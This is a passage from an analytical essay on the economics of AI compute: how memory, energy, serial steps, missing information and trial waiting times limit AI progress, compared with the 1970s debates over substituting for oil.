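The stored context is the easiest part to shrink. In 2025 Jang-Hyun Kim and colleagues presented KVzip, which discards the keys and values a model needs least and makes the stored context three to four times smaller with little loss of quality. TurboQuant, a method from Amir Zandieh and colleagues at Google, instead stores each number in fewer bits, and showed no loss of quality at 3.5 bits and a slight loss at 2.5. Going from 16 bits to 3.5 would let the H200 above hold seven long texts instead of one.

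Adrian Łańcucki and colleagues at Nvidia compressed models' stored context eightfold after a short period of extra training. They then used the freed memory to let the models reason for longer, which improved their answers. Developers who do this gain capability but don't reduce their demand for memory. The savings also overlap with those from newer designs, such as DeepSeek's attention method, which already stores far less context. Compressing the context doesn't reduce the memory that parameters take up.

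Developers can move parameters that a model seldom uses to ordinary memory outside the chip. The connection is typically dozens of times slower than HBM, so this works best when the system can determine in advance which parameters it will need. DeepSeek's Engram design, published in January 2026, uses the last few tokens to look up entries in a large table, so the system can fetch those entries early. Putting a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

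Mixture-of-experts models are harder to move because the router chooses the experts only when a token arrives. KTransformers, a program developed largely at Tsinghua University, keeps most experts in ordinary memory and runs them on the main processor. With about 380 gigabytes of ordinary memory and one graphics card, it can run DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model at roughly ten tokens per second. That may be fast enough for one person, but not for a company with many customers.

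Similar memory savings are possible in training. Covenant-72B's participants kept two sets of records, one for training and one for exchanging updates, and held each on the chips only when needed. If the update records use 32 bits per parameter, moving them off the chips frees 36 gigabytes on each of a participant's eight chips.

Ordinary memory is scarce too, so this partly moves the shortage from one kind of memory to the other. It still helps overall, because a developer who replaces one gigabyte of new HBM with one gigabyte of ordinary memory frees enough factory capacity to make about two more gigabytes of ordinary memory.

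Developers can also save memory during training by discarding a model's intermediate results and recalculating them when they are needed to adjust the parameters. Recalculating all of them adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, or a third more compute. Developers usually recalculate only the results that free the most memory for the least arithmetic, which adds much less compute.

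XQuant, a 2025 method by Aditya Tomar and colleagues, applies this idea to answering questions. It stores a compressed copy of each layer's input and recalculates the keys and values from it. It needed up to 7.7 times less memory, with a very small increase in prediction error. In a model like Llama 3.1 70B, though, each layer's input contains 8,192 numbers, four times as many as the keys and values it would replace. XQuant therefore has to shrink the input first, which complicates the method.

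Recalculating data instead of storing it saves memory but uses more compute and power. This is worthwhile when processors would otherwise sit idle waiting for memory, but not when they are already busy serving many users. The developers of these methods reported all of the savings themselves, mostly from tests on openly available models, and AI companies rarely disclose which methods they use for their largest services. Memory prices rose steeply up to the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that demand was still growing faster than such savings could reduce it.

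## Floors that no other input can lower

A developer short of fast memory can recalculate results instead of storing them, and a developer short of power can buy more efficient chips. Such trades work only until the scarce input reaches a floor, the minimum needed for a given result no matter how much of everything else is available. Economists have debated since the 1970s whether physical production has such floors.

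### Running an economy on less and less oil

In 1972, *The Limits to Growth*, a report by Donella Meadows and colleagues, suggested that continued growth could end in collapse as resources ran out. The economists Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz replied in 1974 with models in which machines or inventions make up for a shrinking supply of oil or copper. *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019) traces the dispute that followed.

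Solow used a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which σ is 1:

Q = K^α · R^β · L^γ, with α + β + γ = 1

Q is output, K is capital, R is the yearly use of the resource and L is labour. He proved that people can keep consuming the same amount forever from a finite stock of the resource if and only if α is larger than β. If they invest the same amount every year, K grows in proportion to time. R can then fall in proportion to K^(−α/β) without reducing output, and total use over all future years is finite only if α/β is above 1.

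With capital's exponent α at 0.3 and oil's exponent β at 0.05, 12% more capital makes up for halving oil use, and ten times as much capital makes up for cutting oil use to a millionth of its original level.

Stiglitz added technical progress at rate λ and population growth at rate n. Consumption per head can then stay constant if n is less than λ/β. With β at 0.05 and the population growing by 1% a year, technical progress of just over 0.05% a year is enough.

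Both proofs are valid, but they assume that output per barrel can rise without limit, which is the point in dispute. Solow acknowledged that he needed this assumption. If output per barrel had a limit, a finite stock would yield a finite total output, and no level of consumption above zero could last forever.

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who wanted economic theory to be consistent with thermodynamics, argued that output per barrel of oil has a limit. He started from Sadi Carnot's result that an engine can turn only part of its heat into work. With steam at 600 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, the maximum is about 66%, however good the engineering. Georgescu-Roegen extended this result to technology in general. Couix objects that pumping oil out of the ground isn't a heat engine, so Carnot's limit doesn't apply to it directly.

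In 1997 Georgescu-Roegen's former student Herman Daly restated the argument using the conservation of mass. He complained that Solow's formula would let a cook bake a cake a thousand times larger from the same ingredients just by using bigger bowls and stirring faster. Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that economists measure output by the value of its services, not its weight. A drinks can now holds the same drink with far less aluminium than it used to need. He added that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years, and that nobody took their infinite horizon seriously.

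Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. The laws of physics set a minimum weight of ingredients for a kilogram of cake, but Daly had no law connecting weight to value. Solow and Stiglitz had no theory of production showing that value per kilogram can rise forever.

### Why σ at extreme ratios matters

Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, writing in the same 1974 journal issue as Solow and Stiglitz, analysed the problem for values of σ other than Solow's value of 1. If σ is above 1, the economy can do without the resource. If σ is below 1, output per unit of the resource has a ceiling, and no constant level of consumption can last forever.

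Even then, the floor may be far below today's use per unit of output. If a resource makes up 5% of costs and σ is 0.5, the CES formula allows at most 20 times today's output per unit of the resource. Given enough capital, a stock that would last 50 years at today's rate of use could therefore yield up to 1,000 years of today's output. In this example, the floor hardly matters for a plan covering the next 50 or 60 years.

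Stiglitz conceded in 1979 that pessimists might expect the elasticity of substitution (σ) to fall as the resource dwindles, and proposed testing this. Couix replies that past data can't show what σ would be with far less of the resource.

Invention can postpone the problem even when σ is close to zero. Hassler and colleagues extend Dasgupta and Heal's analysis with a σ below 1, and still project long-run consumption growth of about 1.9% a year from a finite stock of fossil fuel. This is possible because energy-saving technology in their model can improve forever. If each useful service requires a minimum amount of energy, that improvement must eventually stop.

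### Telling a floor from a steep cost

A true floor holds for every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet. Many limits on AI are weaker. The data floor in the scaling law comes from a formula fitted to particular training methods, and repeating the text already lowers it. An imperfect checker limits accuracy only until someone builds a better one.

Other limits can be overcome, but only with a very large amount of another input. In a thought experiment that Forethought credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, AI researchers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. With unlimited thinkers, a shortage of chips would not cap research, even though the formula implies a cap whenever σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1. The formula must therefore be wrong at the extreme.

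If all 8 billion people on Earth did one operation every ten seconds without a break, they would complete about 2.5 × 10^16 a year. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the same work would take them about 130 million years. Compute therefore has no absolute floor, because human labor could replace machines in principle, but the time required makes this impractical.

Even an unlimited number of thinkers couldn't work out a fact that their information doesn't imply, or finish a chain of dependent steps without doing them in order. They would still need energy, and they would still have to wait for a patient's body to respond to a drug.

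### Missing information and the space to store it

A model can calculate a distant digit of π without having seen it, because the definition of π determines every digit. It can't calculate the year an obscure club was founded. If the training data leave 500 years equally likely, even unlimited computation can't raise the chance of a right answer above 1 in 500. Identifying the year takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits, of information from outside the training data. This floor follows from a theorem of information theory that processing data can't add information about the world.

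Storing facts also takes space. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses this to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret:

parameters needed ≥ bits of facts stored ÷ bits stored per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can memorise per parameter by training models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers compared how many bits it takes to write down each string with and without the model, and counted the difference as memorisation. As they added strings, the total stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

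Other experiments give different values. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per parameter using made-up biographies. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a finished model, also store up to about 2 bits per parameter. That figure is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure ignored partly learned strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.78 bits per parameter when its models memorised random labels. The amount evidently depends on the task and the training.

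None of these values is a physical maximum. A 16-bit parameter could in principle hold 16 bits, more than four times what Morris and colleagues measured. They also found that raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits increased storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the space doesn't hold retrievable facts. A better training method might use more of it. The gain would be smaller for models already reduced to lower precision, since a 4-bit parameter can't hold more than 4 bits.

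Li tested whether models have come to store more facts per parameter over time. He gave them 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If fact storage had improved as fast as reasoning per parameter, accuracy would have risen by about 15 points. Some of the link between size and accuracy may come from how he chose the questions, because he dropped any that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right. That choice doesn't obviously explain the lack of improvement over time.

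Current models appear to be far from using all their storage. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters could hold about 220 billion facts of 9 bits each. But Li cites a 2024 estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. Wikidata has somewhat more than a billion statements, which would use less than 0.1 bits per parameter even at 50 bits each. This is probably because a model needs to see a fact many times to learn it, so it never stores rare facts, however much space it has.

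A model that can search the web avoids the limit on parameters, and Li cites work showing that search succeeds on obscure facts that a model fails to recall from memory. But a search can't find a measurement that nobody has made.

### Steps that must follow one another

Training is a sequence of steps, and each starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. A developer with more chips can process a larger batch of text in each step, which makes the adjustment more accurate and so reduces the number of steps. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that the trade-off roughly follows

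S_min/S + E_min/E = 1

"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" (McCandlish et al., 2018) models the tradeoff between training steps and examples as S_min/S + E_min/E = 1, where S is the number of steps and E is the number of examples processed to reach a given loss. S_min is the fewest steps that could reach that loss with enormous batches, and E_min is the fewest examples that could reach it with tiny ones. This is a CES formula with a σ of 0.5. At a batch size of E_min/S_min, which the paper calls critical, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

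| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples processed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Once the batch reaches the critical size, making it ten times larger takes more than five times the compute and cuts the number of training steps by less than half. After that, adding chips barely shortens the run.

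Each training step also takes a minimum amount of time, because data must pass through the model's layers in order, forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out the adjustments. At each layer, chips have to start a calculation and exchange results. DeepSeek's V3 has 61 layers and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which takes about 235,000 steps. If each layer needs at least a tenth of a millisecond in each direction, those steps take at least 48 minutes. The actual run took about 54 days, roughly 1,600 times as long.

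In 2024 Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated the largest training run that could finish in three months. They found that in runs above about 10^28 operations, chips would sit idle much of the time because of delays in moving data, and that runs above about 10^31 operations would be impossible even if developers accepted wasting most of the hardware's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The first limit is about 20 times that, or two years of growth at the recent pace, and the second is about 20,000 times that.

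A simplified calculation shows where the second limit comes from. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^31 operations trains a model of 290 trillion parameters on 5.8 quadrillion tokens. With V3's batch size, the run needs 92 million steps, so finishing in three months leaves 0.085 seconds per step. If the model has 200 layers, that is about 0.2 milliseconds per layer in each direction, only twice the minimum assumed for V3. The run would also need about 19 times the estimated stock of public text, so text would probably run short first.

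Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found in 2024, however, that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. If that holds at much larger scales, the run could use batches about 20 times larger, and each step could take 1.7 seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also expect larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, to permit much larger runs. The speed of light sets a firmer limit, but a signal needs only about half a microsecond to cross 100 metres of optical fibre. DiLoCo and similar methods reduce the number of exchanges between sites, but each site must still run its steps in sequence.

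A developer could also let the run last longer. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI calculated in 2022 that runs longer than about 14 to 15 months aren't worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake them. If each year's improvement multiplies what a budget can do by e^g, the best length is 1/g years. Improvement of 2.3-fold a year gives about 14 months, but 30% a year gives almost four years. Slower progress in chips and algorithms would therefore make longer runs worthwhile.

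### Energy per operation

An H100 draws 700 watts and does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so each operation uses about 0.7 picojoules. The best-known physical limit is far lower. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. If each operation erases a thousand bits, an H100 uses about 250,000 times the minimum.

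Cooling the chip doesn't get around Landauer's limit. A colder chip releases less heat per erased bit, but a refrigerator has to pump that heat out into warmer surroundings. By Carnot's rule, even a perfect refrigerator uses exactly as much energy as the colder chip saves.

Present chip technology will reach its own efficiency limit long before Landauer's limit. Nearly all chips use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS, which spends energy charging and discharging transistors and the wires between them. A lower voltage saves energy, but at room temperature it takes at least 60 millivolts to change the current through an ordinary transistor tenfold, so if the voltage is too low, transistors leak current even when they are off. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then, with a range from 50 to 1,000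 times.

At the recent improvement rate of 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years, and the low and high ends of the range would take 12 and 21 years. But with a fixed supply of power, a 200-fold gain would support only three and a half years of growth in training compute at the recent pace.

Other kinds of hardware could go beyond the CMOS limit. Even Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything by making every step reversible. Reversible circuits save the most energy when they run slowly, so a developer would need many more of them to do the same work in the same time. Nobody has built a reversible computer that can compete with an AI chip. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of operations needed per answer, so a limit on the energy per operation does not set a fixed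 minimum for the energy per answer.

### Waiting for the physical world

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it 11 months later. Most of that time went into testing and production, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days.

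Some of the waiting is unavoidable because the information doesn't exist yet. Suppose a drug causes a serious side effect in 1 patient in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a trial needs about 3,000 patients, since 0.999^3000 is about 5%. If the side effect takes two years to appear, the trial must also last at least two years. Enrolling more patients makes the answer more precise but doesn't shorten the wait.

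Drug development is currently much slower than this. The industry association BIO found that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years from their first human trials. Moderna's vaccine took nine months. It had unusual advantages, including public money and a pandemic that quickly infected enough of the 30,000 volunteers to show whether the vaccine worked. Still, the difference suggests that much of the usual delay comes from recruitment, funding and waiting between stages, which better organisation could shorten.

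AI has so far mainly shortened the earlier stages of drug development. Starting in 2019, Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung disease and design a drug for it in about 18 months. In June 2025 it published results from a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients, and larger trials were still to come.

Doctors can sometimes avoid a long wait by measuring an early sign of the outcome, such as the amount of virus in an HIV patient's blood. But they have to know that the sign predicts the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

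Computer models can replace experiments when the answer can be worked out from existing data. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins in minutes, where laboratory work could take months or years, because it learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had already measured. No comparable data exist for the long-term effects of a new drug in humans.

Training AI agents on long tasks can involve similar delays. If an agent runs a small business and customers take a month to respond to each decision, the developer gets only 12 rounds of results a year. Running 10,000 agents at once makes each round more informative but no faster. Simulated customers could respond within seconds, but the agent would learn only as much about real customers as the designers had built into the simulation.

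## Keeping output steady versus keeping a trend growing

After 1973, oil-importing countries had to find energy for economies that grew by a few percent a year. AI progress has relied on training compute and algorithmic efficiency that each grow severalfold a year. A saving that would offset decades of growth in an economy's energy demand may therefore offset only months of growth in an AI developer's needs.

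### How long a one-off saving lasts

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold a year. These rates are illustrative, since estimates of algorithmic progress alone range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

Now suppose that developers find a way to train equally good models with a quarter of the compute, and can use it only once. The time this covers is

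years covered = ln(saving) ÷ ln(yearly growth it has to replace)

If nothing else improved, the fourfold saving would keep effective compute on its trend for ln 4 ÷ ln 15 years, or about six months. The table compares this with milder slowdowns and with an economy that needs a quarter as much oil per unit of output.

| What slows down | Growth the saving has to replace | Time a fourfold saving covers |
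|---|---|---|
| Oil supply stops growing while the economy grows 3% a year | 1.03-fold a year | 47 years |
| Training compute grows 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold | 2.3-fold a year | 20 months |
| Training compute stops growing | 5-fold a year | 10 months |
| Training compute and algorithms both stop improving | 15-fold a year | 6 months |

To hold the trend for longer, developers need to keep finding new savings. If compute grows only 2.2-fold a year, algorithms have to improve 6.8-fold a year (15 ÷ 2.2) instead of threefold. Developers would then need a new fourfold saving every 9 months instead of every 15. Known methods such as mixtures of experts don't count towards the extra savings if they are already part of the threefold trend.

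The figure of 2.2 comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which estimates that OpenAI was spending about $6 billion a year on compute in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year in mid-2025. Compute grows faster than spending because chips get cheaper. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations every year, OpenAI's compute grows about threefold a year, and algorithms have to improve about fivefold a year to hold the trend. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

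Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started with a quarter and grew fivefold a year while the supply grew 2.5-fold a year, they would be using all of it after two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

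A developer can get another one-time gain by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. Raising the share of research compute used for those runs from 10% to 40% makes them four times as large but cuts the compute for experiments by a third.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow because larger expansions take longer. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, during which investors wait to see whether the last expansion paid off. Together, these waits delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

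The leading developers' spending has not yet followed this forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

If compute does slow down, algorithmic progress may slow with it, because developers need compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues build this into their forecast of METR's time horizon. In their model,

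growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

All growth rates here are logarithmic. The slope s is about 0.45, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, both parts of the first equation are proportional to that rate. Halving it then halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that used to double every 7 months would double every 14 months.

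With the illustrative rates, the slowdown is much worse under this model. If algorithms improve threefold a year while compute grows fivefold, they improve only 1.7-fold a year when compute growth slows to 2.2-fold. Effective compute then grows 3.8-fold a year instead of 15-fold, so progress that used to take one year takes two.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast that AI agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

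Adding researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. If their number keeps growing, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns to compute, of which there are weak signs in the data, have a larger effect and lengthen the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The size of the delay is less certain than its direction. The slope comes from only two families of models, and the main version of the forecast leaves out research labour, so it assumes that AI researchers cannot make up for missing experiments. Time horizons have also grown faster than the seven-month doubling in the forecast, which shortens the delay because each milestone arrives earlier, perhaps before compute growth slows at all. The model does not easily explain this acceleration, which came after growth in the supply of new chips had fallen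 from its 2023 peak. Developers may have taken a larger share of the chips, or reinforcement learning may have temporarily sped up progress.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms depend even more on compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so if compute stops growing, capability cannot exceed T². The limit is probably less strict for real algorithms, but some of the most valuable ones, including the Transformer, appear to save more compute at larger scale.

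### Does the missing compute matter?

Slower growth would do little harm if the extra compute were hardly improving the models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach and colleagues, comes close to this conclusion. The paper compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The loss, or prediction error, for effective compute C is

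L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Both developers' losses approach the unavoidable minimum of 1.7, so the richer one's lead eventually shrinks. With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is about 0.09, although by then the richer developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues also modeled a case in which the richer developer's spending stops growing after five years, and found that this barely changes the gap. By the tenth year, that developer has 1/580 of the compute it would have had if its spending had kept growing, but the formula predicts that its loss is only about 1.4% higher.

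The same shortfall looks severe when measured by time horizon. At a slope of 0.45, a model trained with 580 times less compute has a horizon about 18 times shorter, which would reduce a 40-hour horizon to just over two hours. Both results can be true, because small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without error in 61% of attempts, while one that is right 95% of the time does so in 8%.

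Gundlach and colleagues accept that tiny differences in loss can hide large differences in ability. For instance, only a few words in ordinary text require arithmetic, but a model has to learn arithmetic to predict them. They also find that the richer developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps. The time horizon is the better measure for anyone who wants AI to finish long tasks.

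Their evidence from actual models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, cheap models have been catching up with the best ones, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive. The argument also assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year after spending levels off. This couldn't happen in Whitfill and colleagues' model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in an older report that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully make up for slower growth in compute.

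### A 10% shortage of energy and of compute

Before 1973, fossil energy made up a little under 3% of American output. Compute is a far larger part of an AI developer's costs. In 2025 Anthropic spent 58% of its operating expenses on compute and infrastructure ($7.33 billion of $12.65 billion), according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* imply about 53% for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 spending gives about 57% for MiniMax and 62% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers.

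Under the cost-share rule, a 10% shortage of an input lowers output by about 0.3% if the input makes up 3% of costs, and by 5.5% if it makes up 55%. The next table uses the CES formula to show how the loss depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

| σ | Loss from 10% less energy (3% of costs) | Loss from 10% less compute (55% of costs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.3% | 5.7% |
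| 0.1 | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.02 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |

For energy, the loss can be negligible or ruinous depending on the elasticity of substitution (σ), but for compute, more than half of the worst-case loss occurs even when σ is 1. Finding that compute is easier to replace than it seemed would therefore be much less reassuring than the same finding was for oil.

However, the first column measures a loss to a whole economy, while the second measures a loss to one industry. An airline, which may spend a quarter of its budget on fuel, is a closer parallel to an AI developer than a country is. Spending on AI is still only around 1% of world output, so a shortage of compute would do far more damage to AI progress than to national income.

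The rule may also understate the loss, because it assumes a company can buy as much of an input as it wants at the going price. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand "exceeds available compute". Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Such a company can lose much more from missing a chip than the chip would have cost.

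A 10% shortage is also small by AI standards. If a developer's compute grows 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, it falls 10% below the old trend in less than seven weeks and 56% below it in a year.

### Why savings may not end a shortage

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new purposes. Economists call the extra use that greater efficiency encourages the rebound effect. When it is large enough to raise total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox.

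Suppose a developer halves both the compute and the price per answer. If a 1% cut in price raises the number of answers people want by ε percent, the number of answers is multiplied by 2^ε and the total compute used by 2^(ε − 1).

| ε | Answers | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |

Estimates of the rebound for energy vary widely. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2021 and concluded that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. In the same year, Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern estimated a rebound of around 100% in the United States after four years, which would mean greater efficiency saved almost no energy. After the oil shocks, high prices limited the rebound. Efficient cars made driving cheaper than it would otherwise have been, but petrol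 still cost more than before.

In AI, total use has kept growing as costs fell. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that demand has risen faster than the cost of compute has fallen, so total spending keeps climbing. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, but that it is still short of compute. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic made customers' usage limits run out faster at busy times. In the same period, OpenAI began closing its video service Sora as demand for its coding assistant surged.

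Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) roughly estimates that, for a model of fixed size, the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use has been growing about tenfold a year. The comparison is loose because some of the growth in use may come from smaller models that need less compute per token.

None of this gives a reliable value of ε for AI. People use more AI partly because it is cheaper and partly because it has become more capable. No one has separated the two effects, so lower prices may explain only a small part of the growth in use.

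Rebound is also less of a drawback for AI developers than it was for oil importers. Governments in the 1970s wanted to buy less oil, so extra driving worked against them. Developers mostly want better models and more answers. If every chip is already in use, a method that halves the compute per answer doubles the number of answers, though the shortage may remain. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage the largest models will become more expensive and be used mainly for the most valuable work, such as programming, while ordinary users move to smaller models that soon match today's best.

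### Where AI has the advantage

AI developers can adjust much faster than the owners of cars and furnaces could. As long as total computing capacity keeps growing quickly, most of their chips are no more than a year or two old. Developers can also change the software on old chips immediately.

In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all together, so the large model reads its parameters from memory only once for several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this raises the total output of a group of chips 1.6- to 2-fold. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, this gain covers the difference for five to eight months.

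Such improvements have recently added a good deal to the gains from new chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Part of the difference probably comes from faster memory in the newer chips rather than from software.

Some of these savings have a low limit. Epoch AI's model of how chips serve users fits real tests best if chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory-reading speed. If so, perfect software could speed up arithmetic at most 1.5-fold and memory reading at most 3.3-fold. Methods that need less arithmetic or less memory reading could save more.

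AI systems may also help find further ways to save inputs, which no oil-saving machine could do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Models also tend to beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but they often fail at complex debugging.

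This uneven ability could produce a burst of progress that soon fades. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to nothing, total efficiency at most doubles. Further progress then depends on the other process, which AI hasn't made easier to improve.

For effective compute to keep growing 15-fold a year while training compute grows 2.2-fold, the compute needed for a given result would have to halve every 4.3 months through better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, halving takes 7.6 months, so AI would have to make algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that slower compute growth also slows the search for better algorithms, halving would take about 15 months without AI's help, and AI would have to speed up progress about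 3.6 times. Forethought's median estimate of the initial speed-up is eightfold, but that is for AI that can replace every human researcher, which today's systems can't do.
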